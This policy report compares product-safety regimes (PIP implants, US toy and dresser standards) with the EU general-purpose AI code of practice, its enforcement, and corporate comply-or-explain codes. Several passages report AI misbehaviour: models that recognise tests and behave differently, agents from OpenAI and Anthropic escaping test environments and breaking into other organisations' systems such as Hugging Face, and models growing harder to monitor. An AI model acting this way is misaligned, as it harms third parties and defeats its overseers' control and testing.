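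The 2017 evaluation is more convincing on resources. In the few countries with usable data, budgets stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2013. Inspections rose by 21% but laboratory tests fell by 7%. Testing is expensive, and an officer can usually test only a few products a week, so authorities in some sectors check only the paperwork.

Five years later, the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) was more positive about the wider system of essential requirements, standards and certification. Much of its evidence is opinion. For example, 174 of 207 respondents (84%) considered harmonised standards an effective voluntary way to comply. The respondents know the system well, but many also earn their living from it. The Commission accepted that it could not attribute trends in Safety Gate to the rules. Similarly, an earlier evaluation for toys estimated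 manufacturers' one-off costs at €140–200 million but could not quantify the benefits.

The Commission now plans to tighten enforcement. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reports that a draft law would make online marketplaces liable, fund market surveillance through a fee, and centralise some of the work.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. EU law required a notified body to certify them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, to do this. In the file it submitted, PIP listed a medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, but for years it filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

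TÜV Rheinland examined the design file, assessed PIP's quality system and visited periodically to check that the company was still applying it. Between November 1998 and PIP's liquidation in 2010, it made eight visits and announced all of them in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. Employees later told investigators that they had hidden the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold, so comparing the two figures might have exposed the fraud.

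After surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures, French regulators inspected PIP's factory in March 2010, discovered the unapproved gel and stopped sales. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness. Many women had their implants removed. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for aggravated fraud.

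PIP had no money left, so patients sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

The Court held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make unannounced visits. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages from a careless certifier.

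National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had been given no reason to be suspicious. In another patient's case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in May 2021, eleven years after the discovery of the gel. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million in provisional damages to 20,000 women.

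The German result follows from how the law defined the certifier's job. An auditor who reads a company's quality manual learns what the company says it does. Such an audit can catch honest mistakes, such as a missing procedure or an untrained employee, but it will usually miss deliberate fraud because the company writes the documents itself. A laboratory test of a few implants bought from hospitals would have been much harder to cheat.

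EU legislators accepted at least some of this criticism. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. Governments have also supervised certifiers more closely. The European Commission found that they suspended or withdrew two to four authorisations a year in 2010–2012 and 72 in 2013, though the database had no category for suspensions before 2013. Weak certifiers remain a problem. Some have turned out to be letterbox companies whose parent firms outside the EU do the actual work. In 2020 national authorities and industry groups questioned the practices of a body that certified protective face masks and seemed to outsource almost all its work.

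### When American regulators must rely on a voluntary standard

In the United States, a voluntary standard can prevent the regulator from making a mandatory one. Under amendments Congress passed in 1981, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury and companies are likely to comply substantially. To impose its own standard, the agency must find that at least one of these conditions is not met, that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. Companies can challenge these findings in court.

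The law does not say what percentage counts as substantial compliance. A voluntary standard gains some legal force once the CPSC has relied on it in this way, because a company that learns its product fails the standard must then report the failure to the agency.

The rule is reasonable because the CPSC is a small agency, and the people who make cribs or ladders often know more about them than its staff do. But it also lets an industry delay regulation by offering to revise its own standard whenever the agency begins to write one. The agency then has to judge whether the revision is adequate, often with several years of injury data from products that met the old version.

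The two conditions are also useful for thinking about AI. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments examined something close to the second condition, whether companies comply. It could not show whether full compliance would have reduced the risks enough.

Congress can bypass the CPSC's usual findings by making a particular standard mandatory itself, and it has done so for toys and for dressers.

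### Toy safety: ASTM F963

The National Bureau of Standards published a voluntary toy safety standard in 1976. ASTM, a private standards organisation, replaced it with F963 in 1986. F963 covers hazards such as sharp edges, small parts, cords and excessive noise.

Congress acted in response to both a gap in a voluntary standard and a failure to enforce a mandatory rule. In 2005 a 20-month-old boy died after swallowing small magnets that had come loose from a building set. Magnets can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and perforate it. The manufacturer recalled 3.8 million sets in March 2006, but ASTM did not add requirements for magnets to its voluntary standard until 2007. Also in 2007, Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. A mandatory federal rule had banned such paint since 1978, so in these cases a binding rule had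 failed because it was not adequately enforced.

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008 made F963 mandatory from 10 February 2009. The standard had been voluntary for almost 33 years, or 23 counting only the ASTM version. The Act also required manufacturers and importers to have children's products tested by laboratories that the CPSC accepts.

ASTM still writes the standard. When it notifies the CPSC of a revision, the new version becomes mandatory after 180 days unless the agency decides within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. The 2023 version took effect in April 2024. This process keeps the law reasonably up to date without a long rulemaking each time.

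Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013, but the CPSC's estimate of toy-related injuries treated in emergency rooms was roughly 230,000 in both 2007 and 2023. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the law. Recalls were exceptionally frequent in 2008, and independent testing and stricter lead limits arrived around the same time as the mandatory standard. Many of the injuries involve falls from scooters, which happen even when the scooter has no defect.

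### Falling dressers: ASTM F2057 and the STURDY Act

A toddler who opens a dresser's drawers and climbs them can pull it down onto herself. ASTM published a voluntary standard on this hazard, F2057, in 2000. In its main test, an empty dresser on a hard, level floor had to stay upright with one drawer open and a 50-pound (23 kg) weight on that drawer.

Between 2000 and early 2022 the CPSC recorded nearly 200 deaths of children in accidents with falling dressers and similar furniture, sometimes with a television on top. It estimates that emergency departments treated about 60,000 children for injuries from such accidents between 2006 and 2021.

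Some of these products did not meet the standard. In 2015, after two children had died under its Malm chests, IKEA offered customers free kits for anchoring them to the wall. In June 2016, after another death, it recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States because they were unstable unless anchored and did not meet F2057. A recall reaches only some owners, and in 2017 another child died under a recalled dresser.

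The standard's weakness soon became a bigger problem than noncompliance. When CPSC staff later tested 188 units, about nine in ten passed the stability requirements. But the 50-pound test, though cheap and easy to repeat, did not reproduce conditions in homes, where dressers are full of clothes and often stand on carpet, and a child may open several drawers at once. Research for the CPSC at the University of Michigan also showed that a climbing child exerts a greater tipping force than a motionless object of the same weight.

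The CPSC announced in November 2017 that it was considering a mandatory rule and adopted one in October 2022. Two months later, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which bereaved parents had campaigned for. The act required the CPSC to adopt a voluntary standard in place of its own rule if the standard's tests protected children weighing up to 60 pounds (27 kg) and took account of carpet, full drawers, multiple open drawers and the forces of climbing. In February 2023, ASTM published a version of its standard that met these conditions. It became mandatory on 1 September 2023, after 23 years of voluntary standards.

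ASTM had debated stronger tests for years, then finished its standard within about two months of the Act. The CPSC's own rule was due to take effect that May, so a standard would become mandatory whether or not the committee wrote it. This suggests that a voluntary process can move quickly if the alternative is bad enough for its participants. The effect on injuries will take longer to appear, because families keep dressers for decades. It will also be hard to measure, since tip-over injuries were already falling in the 2010s, probably in part because people got rid of heavy tube televisions.

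### What made standards work, and whether AI is similar

These cases suggest that a standard is most likely to protect people if the hazard is measurable, the tests are repeatable, someone independent examines the product, and injury data show when the standard is wrong. Advanced AI models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

Choking is one of the easiest hazards to measure. In the United States, a toy for children under three must not contain or release a part that fits inside a cylinder 1¼ inches (32 mm) wide, roughly the size of a small child's throat. An evaluator can count how many hacking exercises an AI model completes, but the harm the model does also depends on who uses it, what safeguards the developer has added, and how well the victims have protected their systems, so evaluators cannot tell from the score how much skill is too much. For other risks, such as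 a model deceiving the people who supervise it, there is no agreed unit of measurement.

When a product has no suitable standard, European inspectors can partly fill the gap by borrowing from standards for similar products. The European Commission has described a five-step method for this and tried it on products including air fryers and wireless chargers. An AI regulator could borrow a good deal from computer security, particularly for protecting model weights, but would find much less to borrow for testing whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

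Repeatability is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a laboratory can run the same model on the same questions many times and report the average. For two laboratories to agree, the standard must also fix the effort and computing power they use. However, AI testing has two problems that dresser testing does not. Models may have seen the test questions in training, and some recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers also update their models after release, so last month's result may not apply to the current version. As with the dresser standard, drafters who want a repeatable test may choose one that leaves out the most dangerous conditions.

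AI could compare best on independent checks. Inspectors cannot open billions of parcels, but a well-funded authority could test every one of the most capable AI models, because only a few companies develop them. It would need access to the models themselves, since an outside evaluator who read only a developer's test report would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was when it read PIP's files.

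An inspector can buy a dresser anonymously, and an evaluator can likewise use the public version of a model as an ordinary customer. This helps to detect a developer that submits a safer version for official testing than the one it releases. But to test models that a company uses only internally, or to find out what a model can do without its safeguards, the evaluator needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

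The comparison with product safety fails most seriously on injury data. Surgeons' reports of ruptures exposed PIP, and the CPSC could show that the dresser standard was inadequate because it had counted the deaths. Some AI harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, are frequent enough to count, though a victim of fraud may never learn that the criminal used a model. The most severe risks do not produce a series of accidents that regulators can learn from. A single epidemic caused with a model's help could do more harm than all dresser accidents combined. For these risks, regulators would have to revise the standard using test results, near misses and expert judgement, which companies can dispute more easily than recorded deaths.

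## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Companies that provide these models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and many have signed a code of practice that describes how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that refuse to sign have the same duties. The code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, but the European Commission can still find them in breach.

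### The legal effect of the code

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider may contest this.

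Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard brings. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, describes the codes' legal effect as limited and confirms that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The belief that signing does create one is a common mistake, and some legal summaries encourage it by putting codes and standards on the same level. For example, the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes both as ways to "ensure compliance".

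Suppose a provider tests a model's hacking ability exactly as the code describes. If the code were a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to accept the evaluation as sufficient until it had evidence to the contrary. Currently, following the code counts in the provider's favour, but the Commission still judges each case on its facts. It may decide that the model needed more testing without first needing evidence that the provider's tests were inadequate. In most cases the difference is probably small, because the Commission has publicly called the code adequate and would find it awkward to fine a company for following it. The difference matters more for risks that the drafters did not foresee.

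### Who wrote the code

None of the EU institutions had originally proposed codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for the models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators apparently took the idea from this paper when they added codes of practice during the final, closed talks on the Act.

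The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Its consultation in summer 2024 drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting that September. The office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text, and 13 of them produced the final version. They were unpaid, and most had a background in computer science or AI governance. A majority were at institutions outside the EU. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented in four rounds. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

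Unlike a standards committee, the code's chairs did not have to reach consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed. This made the process much faster than standard-setting and made it harder for any single group to block a clause.

Companies nevertheless had better access than anyone else. The chairs held separate workshops with the providers of general-purpose models. Other participants met the chairs in four plenary sessions, where few people had a chance to speak, although the chairs could also agree to separate meetings. The wording of *Article 56*, the Act's provision on codes of practice, supports this arrangement. The article lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in the drafting, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process".

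Favouring the providers is arguably reasonable, since the duties fall only on them and they know the technology best. The risk, as with technical standards, is that the text ends up close to what the companies already do. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether this happened, because the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

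The AI Office wrote the template for the summary of training data itself rather than leaving it to the chairs. The template is binding on every provider, whether or not it has signed the code. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had nevertheless published only sketchy information or none at all.

### Approval, general validity and common rules

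The chairs who wrote the code could not give it legal effect. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the code was adequate. Providers could rely on it from then on.

Lawyers had some reason to doubt whether an adequacy assessment was enough. The Act referred to an "approved" code, and the only procedure it described with that word required the Commission to adopt an implementing act. The Commission's explanations were inconsistent until its July 2025 guidelines settled on the adequacy assessment. The 2026 amendments remove most of the doubt, because the European Parliament and Council state that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. The Commission now makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

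The implementing act would also have given the code "general validity within the Union". The Act never explained what this meant. On one reading, the code would have become the only acceptable way for a company to show compliance, whether or not it had signed. A voluntary code could then have become compulsory without new legislation. The Commission never used the power, and the July 2026 amendments abolished it on the grounds that such a step was not strictly necessary for codes with limited legal effect. Older guides to the Act and some online copies of Article 56 still describe the power.

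The Commission can still impose common rules under Article 56(9) if it finds the code inadequate. It could also have done so if no code had been finished by 2 August 2025. During the drafting, this power gave companies a good reason to cooperate, since rules written by the Commission alone might have been considerably stricter. The threat is weaker now because the Commission would first have to reverse its own assessment of the code.

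### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight small firms have since disappeared from it without a published explanation, and one has joined. No major developer has left, but neither Meta nor large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba appear on either version.

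Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that the copyright rules were an overreach and that other parts of the code would harm innovation. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Act does not clearly provide for signing only the safety chapter, though it lets providers of less powerful models leave that chapter out. But the Commission accepted xAI's partial signature, and no one seems likely to challenge it in court.

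Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some substance. For example, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their most capable models but does not mention outside evaluators, whereas the code normally requires them. Signing is voluntary, which weakens the objection, but only partly, because the Commission to some extent uses the code as a yardstick for companies that haven't signed.

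### What a company gains and loses by signing

The European Commission sets out most of the consequences in its published answers to companies' questions.

| | Company that signs | Company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the code and reports on how it does so | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Supervision | The AI Office concentrates on whether the company keeps to the code | The company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models |
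| Delays after signing | The AI Office assumes good faith and offers to help | No equivalent assurance |
| Fines | The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount | The same maximum, without this possible reduction |
| Changing course | May withdraw at any time | May sign at any time |

Only some of these advantages have a basis in the Act, such as the right to rely on the code and the possible reduction in fines. The promise of lighter supervision is a policy that the Commission could change. Still, for a company that already does most of what the code requires, signing requires little extra work and saves it from inventing and defending its own method of compliance.

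A company that withdraws from the code keeps all its duties under the Act, and it would have to explain its alternative measures to officials who had just seen it abandon the recognised ones. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, and signatories can choose whether to sign the updated text. Companies therefore have some leverage over revisions, since a much stricter version might lose signatures.

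### From a security commitment to a fine

In Commitment 6 of the safety and security chapter, a signatory promises adequate cybersecurity to protect its model and the physical infrastructure behind it from theft and unauthorised access. It must set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and its own staff, and take measures that achieve that goal. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

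In a hypothetical case, a signatory's security goal includes protecting against dishonest employees, but a single engineer can copy the weights of its best model without anyone else's approval.

1. The AI Office asks the company how it protects the weights. If the company does not answer, the Office can send a further request, and continued silence can lead to a fine.
2. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
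3. The Commission may open a dialogue with the company about improvements. If the evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, and it can restrict or withdraw the model.
4. If the Commission concludes that the company intentionally or negligently failed to protect the model adequately, it can fine the company after hearing its defence. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

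For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The fine would be for breaching Article 55(1)(d), the legal duty of cybersecurity, because breaking Commitment 6 is not an offence in itself. If the company could prove that other controls made theft by an employee very unlikely, it might have broken the code without breaking the law. But it could no longer cite the code as proof of compliance and would have to show that its security met the legal duty.

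The dialogue in the third step can also turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, for instance by requiring two people to approve any copying of weights, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make that offer binding and close the matter. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a similar power over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a provider builds on its own model. Under the new Articles 75b and 75c, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a company that breaks such a commitment can face a fine and a daily penalty while the breach continues. These powers are the Act's most direct way to make a company's own promise enforceable, but they are available only once the authorities have begun to act.

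### Earlier European codes on privacy and disinformation

The AI Act had two precedents. One was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has allowed industry associations to write codes of conduct since 2018. A data protection authority must approve each code. A company can then cite its adherence as partial evidence that it complies with the GDPR, and authorities consider adherence when they set fines.

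GDPR codes of conduct spread slowly. The Belgian and French authorities approved the first two EU-wide codes, both for cloud computing services, only in 2021. One likely reason is that the GDPR requires more supervision than the AI Act does. Each private-sector code needs an accredited monitoring body, which must suspend or exclude companies that break the rules and can itself be fined for failing to do so. The AI code has no such body, which made it easier to launch, but the AI Office, a small public authority, has to do monitoring that the industry would otherwise have paid for.

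The EU's code on disinformation shows how a voluntary code can later acquire legal consequences. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to the first version in 2018, and 34 organisations signed a stronger one in 2022. It covered subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts, fact-checking and researchers' access to data. Twitter, now called X, left in May 2023 without penalty, because the law at that time attached no consequences to membership.

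In February 2025 the Commission and the member states' digital regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, with effect from 1 July 2025. Following it now counts as a possible way for very large platforms to reduce the risks they create. These platforms must pay for annual independent audits, which also check whether they have kept their commitments under the code. The preamble to the Act also allows the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether a platform has broken the law.

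Stronger legal effects gave companies a reason to promise less. In January 2025, shortly before the conversion, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments, though it remained a signatory for other parts. A list of signatories can therefore stay the same while its members withdraw from the more demanding commitments, so it would be useful to know how fully each signatory of the AI code carries out each measure.

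Leaving the disinformation code did not exempt X from the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act for its misleading blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers' access to data. The code also covered the last two subjects, but the fine was based entirely on duties in the Act. Meta's refusal to sign the AI code similarly leaves its legal duties unchanged, and it loses an easy way of proving compliance.

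### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had duties under the Act for a year before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to punish breaches. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission's new powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The July amendments require the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but they set no figure and leave funding to the normal budget process. The Office has since set up channels to hear from complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler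 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv reported that the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protected the models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It didn't write to every developer about safety, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

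OpenAI and Anthropic then received further questions, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

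The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preseparately preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole code, and could start that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No company has yet paid a fine under these rules, and nobody knows how much weight the Commission will give to a signature in a disputed case.

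The Future Society and two other organisations want the Commission to go much further. In an open letter described by Uuk and supported by researchers such as Stuart Russell, they call for full enforcement of both the Act and the code. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The PIP scandal supports their argument. A staff of 36 could examine a few models closely, but probably not every important model and its updates.

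### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may fall outside the Act, because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market. Lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore cannot act on the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the dispute as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

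The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, carried out to gather data. A test that was supposed to stay inside a sealed environment does not fit that definition well, even if the agent breaks into a real company's network.

Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. If the exclusion covered everything a company did before release, the word "development" would have little effect. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

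A court might reconcile the two provisions by asking whether the model was already on the EU market. If it was, the exclusion for testing before market placement would no longer protect the provider, and a dangerous test could be evidence that the provider had assessed the model's risks badly. This could matter for OpenAI, since Stan describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident as OpenAI's flagship. The Commission would find it harder to make a case if the provider had never offered the model to anyone.

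The code cannot settle whether the Act covers models before their release. Commitment 6 requires security throughout a model's life, so a signatory may well have promised to protect an unreleased model. But the code is only a means of showing compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and it cannot extend the Act. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the parts of the code that deal with unreleased models will be purely voluntary, and the Commission will be unable to enforce them with fines.

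### The sample pledge under the code

The code comes close to requiring the first half of the hypothetical developer's pledge, which is to have an outside evaluator test each model for dangerous cyber capability before release. Every signatory must assess its most capable models for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must normally use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

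The developer may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer has searched early and properly for a qualified evaluator and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The pledge on the website has no exceptions, so in this respect it is stricter than the code.

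The code does less to make the promise to publish the result binding. Under the code, the developer sends the AI Office a detailed report on the model, including the evaluations. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. It may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would help an attacker. The public might therefore learn less than the pledge guarantees, although the regulator would learn more.

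If a signatory released the model without any outside test and neither exception applied, the AI Office could ask why. The developer would then have to show that its own testing satisfied Article 55, as under a harmonised standard. If it could not show this, its commitments under the code might still reduce the fine. A hospital that lost data to a criminal using the model could complain to the AI Office, but the code gives the hospital no right to compensation.

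A developer that had not signed the code would also have to account for the missing test. The Commission expects such companies to explain how their own measures meet the Act, and suggests they compare those measures with the code point by point. The developer might answer that its experts knew the model better than any outsider, and the Commission could accept that. This is close to a duty to comply or explain, except that the explanation goes to the AI Office and the public may never see it.

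## Comply or explain: the device and its record in corporate governance

Comply or explain requires a company to follow a provision of a code or explain publicly why it does not. Britain introduced it for listed companies in the early 1990s, and the EU later made member states adopt a version. Companies now follow governance codes much more often than they did, though those that depart from a code often give poor explanations. It is less clear whether the codes have improved companies' performance.

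### What the Cadbury Report made compulsory

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee to restore confidence in British company accounts. Its chairman was Adrian Cadbury, who had run the Cadbury chocolate company. The collapse of the bank BCCI and of Robert Maxwell's publishing empire that year drew far more attention to the committee's work than he had expected. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) published its report, usually called the Cadbury Report, on 1 December 1992.

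The report contained a Code of Best Practice for the boards of listed companies. The code recommended, for example, that no one person should have unchecked power at the top of a company, that boards should have at least three non-executive directors (directors who are not part of the management), and that non-executives should form an audit committee. Following the code was optional, but the Stock Exchange intended to require every listed company registered in the UK to state whether it did so and "to give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". The report called for this requirement to start with financial years ending after 30 June 1993. The Exchange could publicly censure a company that failed to make the statement.

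A company could therefore reject every recommendation without breaking a rule, as long as it said so and gave reasons. Falsely claiming to have an audit committee, however, would be a breach. The committee behind the recommendations wanted auditors to review the statement before publication, but only where they could verify compliance objectively. For example, an auditor can easily check whether an audit committee exists, but not whether its members think independently.

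The committee believed a voluntary code with compulsory disclosure would work better than a statute. A statute would set only a minimum standard, and boards might follow its letter and ignore its spirit. Under a voluntary code, shareholders could press companies to adopt good practice while allowing for unusual circumstances. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support the code.

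The code contained little that was new to well-run companies. Around two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies already had audit committees, and the committee that wrote the code said it closely reflected existing best practice. This is partly why compliance rates were later high.

### The British, German and EU rules

The FRC now writes the UK Corporate Governance Code, the successor to the Cadbury code. Companies must apply the code's broad principles, but they may depart from its more specific provisions if they explain why. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets, enforces the listing rule that requires companies to report on both.

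Germany put the duty into a statute in 2002. Under section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board and supervisory board of a listed company must declare every year whether they have followed the German code's recommendations and will follow them in future. The statute has required reasons for departures only since 2009. Because the declaration also covers the future, a company that changes its plans during the year must correct the declaration.

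The EU followed with Directive 2006/46/EC. The directive requires listed companies to name a governance code, report how they apply it and give reasons for any departure, according to the European Commission's *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011). The rule is now in Article 20 of the 2013 accounting directive.

| | UK listing rule | Section 161 in Germany | EU accounting directive |
|---|---|---|---|
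| What the company must state | Which provisions it did not follow, for how long, and why | Which recommendations it has not followed or will not follow, and why | Which code applies, which parts it departs from, and why |
| Who checks | Auditors review some verifiable provisions, and the FCA enforces the rule | Auditors check that the company has made the declaration, but not whether it is true | Auditors check that the company has provided the information |
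| What a false statement can cost | Public censure or a fine, and sometimes damages to investors | A court can annul the shareholders' vote approving the directors' conduct | Member states choose the penalties, and must make directors liable at least to the company |

German courts have used this penalty. In February 2009 the Federal Court of Justice annulled votes approving the conduct of Deutsche Bank's directors. The bank had declared that it followed the code, but its supervisory board had not reported a member's conflict of interest as the code recommended. The annulment embarrassed the directors but cost them no money, because under German law such a vote does not waive the company's claims against them.

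British investors can claim damages for a false statement in an annual report, but they must show that they relied on it and that senior managers knew it was untrue or were reckless about whether it was true. Few investors could prove that they bought shares because of a sentence about the audit committee. Fines over a governance statement alone also seem to be very rare.

A company runs some legal risk if it makes a false statement, but almost none if it gives a vague explanation. This is because "the board considers its arrangements appropriate" is a reason of sorts, and these rules leave shareholders, rather than an official, to decide whether it is good enough.

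### Compliance rates rose

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud's *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005) is the most detailed study of the British code's early years. They read the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from December 1998 to June 2004. For each report they recorded whether the company followed each of eight provisions of the Combined Code, which had replaced Cadbury's in 1998, for a total of 10,288 observations. A journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), reports the same trend.

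Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. Fewer than one company in ten followed all eight provisions at the start, but 56% did by 2004. The largest increases came in two areas where the 1998 code went further than Cadbury's. The share of companies with a senior independent director, to whom shareholders can take concerns about the chairman, rose from 57% to 92%. The share that limited executives' contracts to a year, which makes it cheaper to dismiss them, rose from 35% to 80%. Compliance with the older recommendation on audit committees hardly changed.

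This pattern suggests that the code itself had an effect, though companies also had more room to improve on the new provisions. Other pressures helped too. From 2002, for instance, listed companies had to give shareholders an advisory vote on directors' pay, which probably made long contracts harder to defend.

Compliance stayed high. In 2014, 94% of companies followed every provision or all but one or two, according to an FRC figure in Hinks (2015), *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’*. The FRC now examines 100 annual reports each year and counts the companies that depart from at least one provision. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) adds the latest:

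| Year of review | Companies out of 100 with at least one departure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

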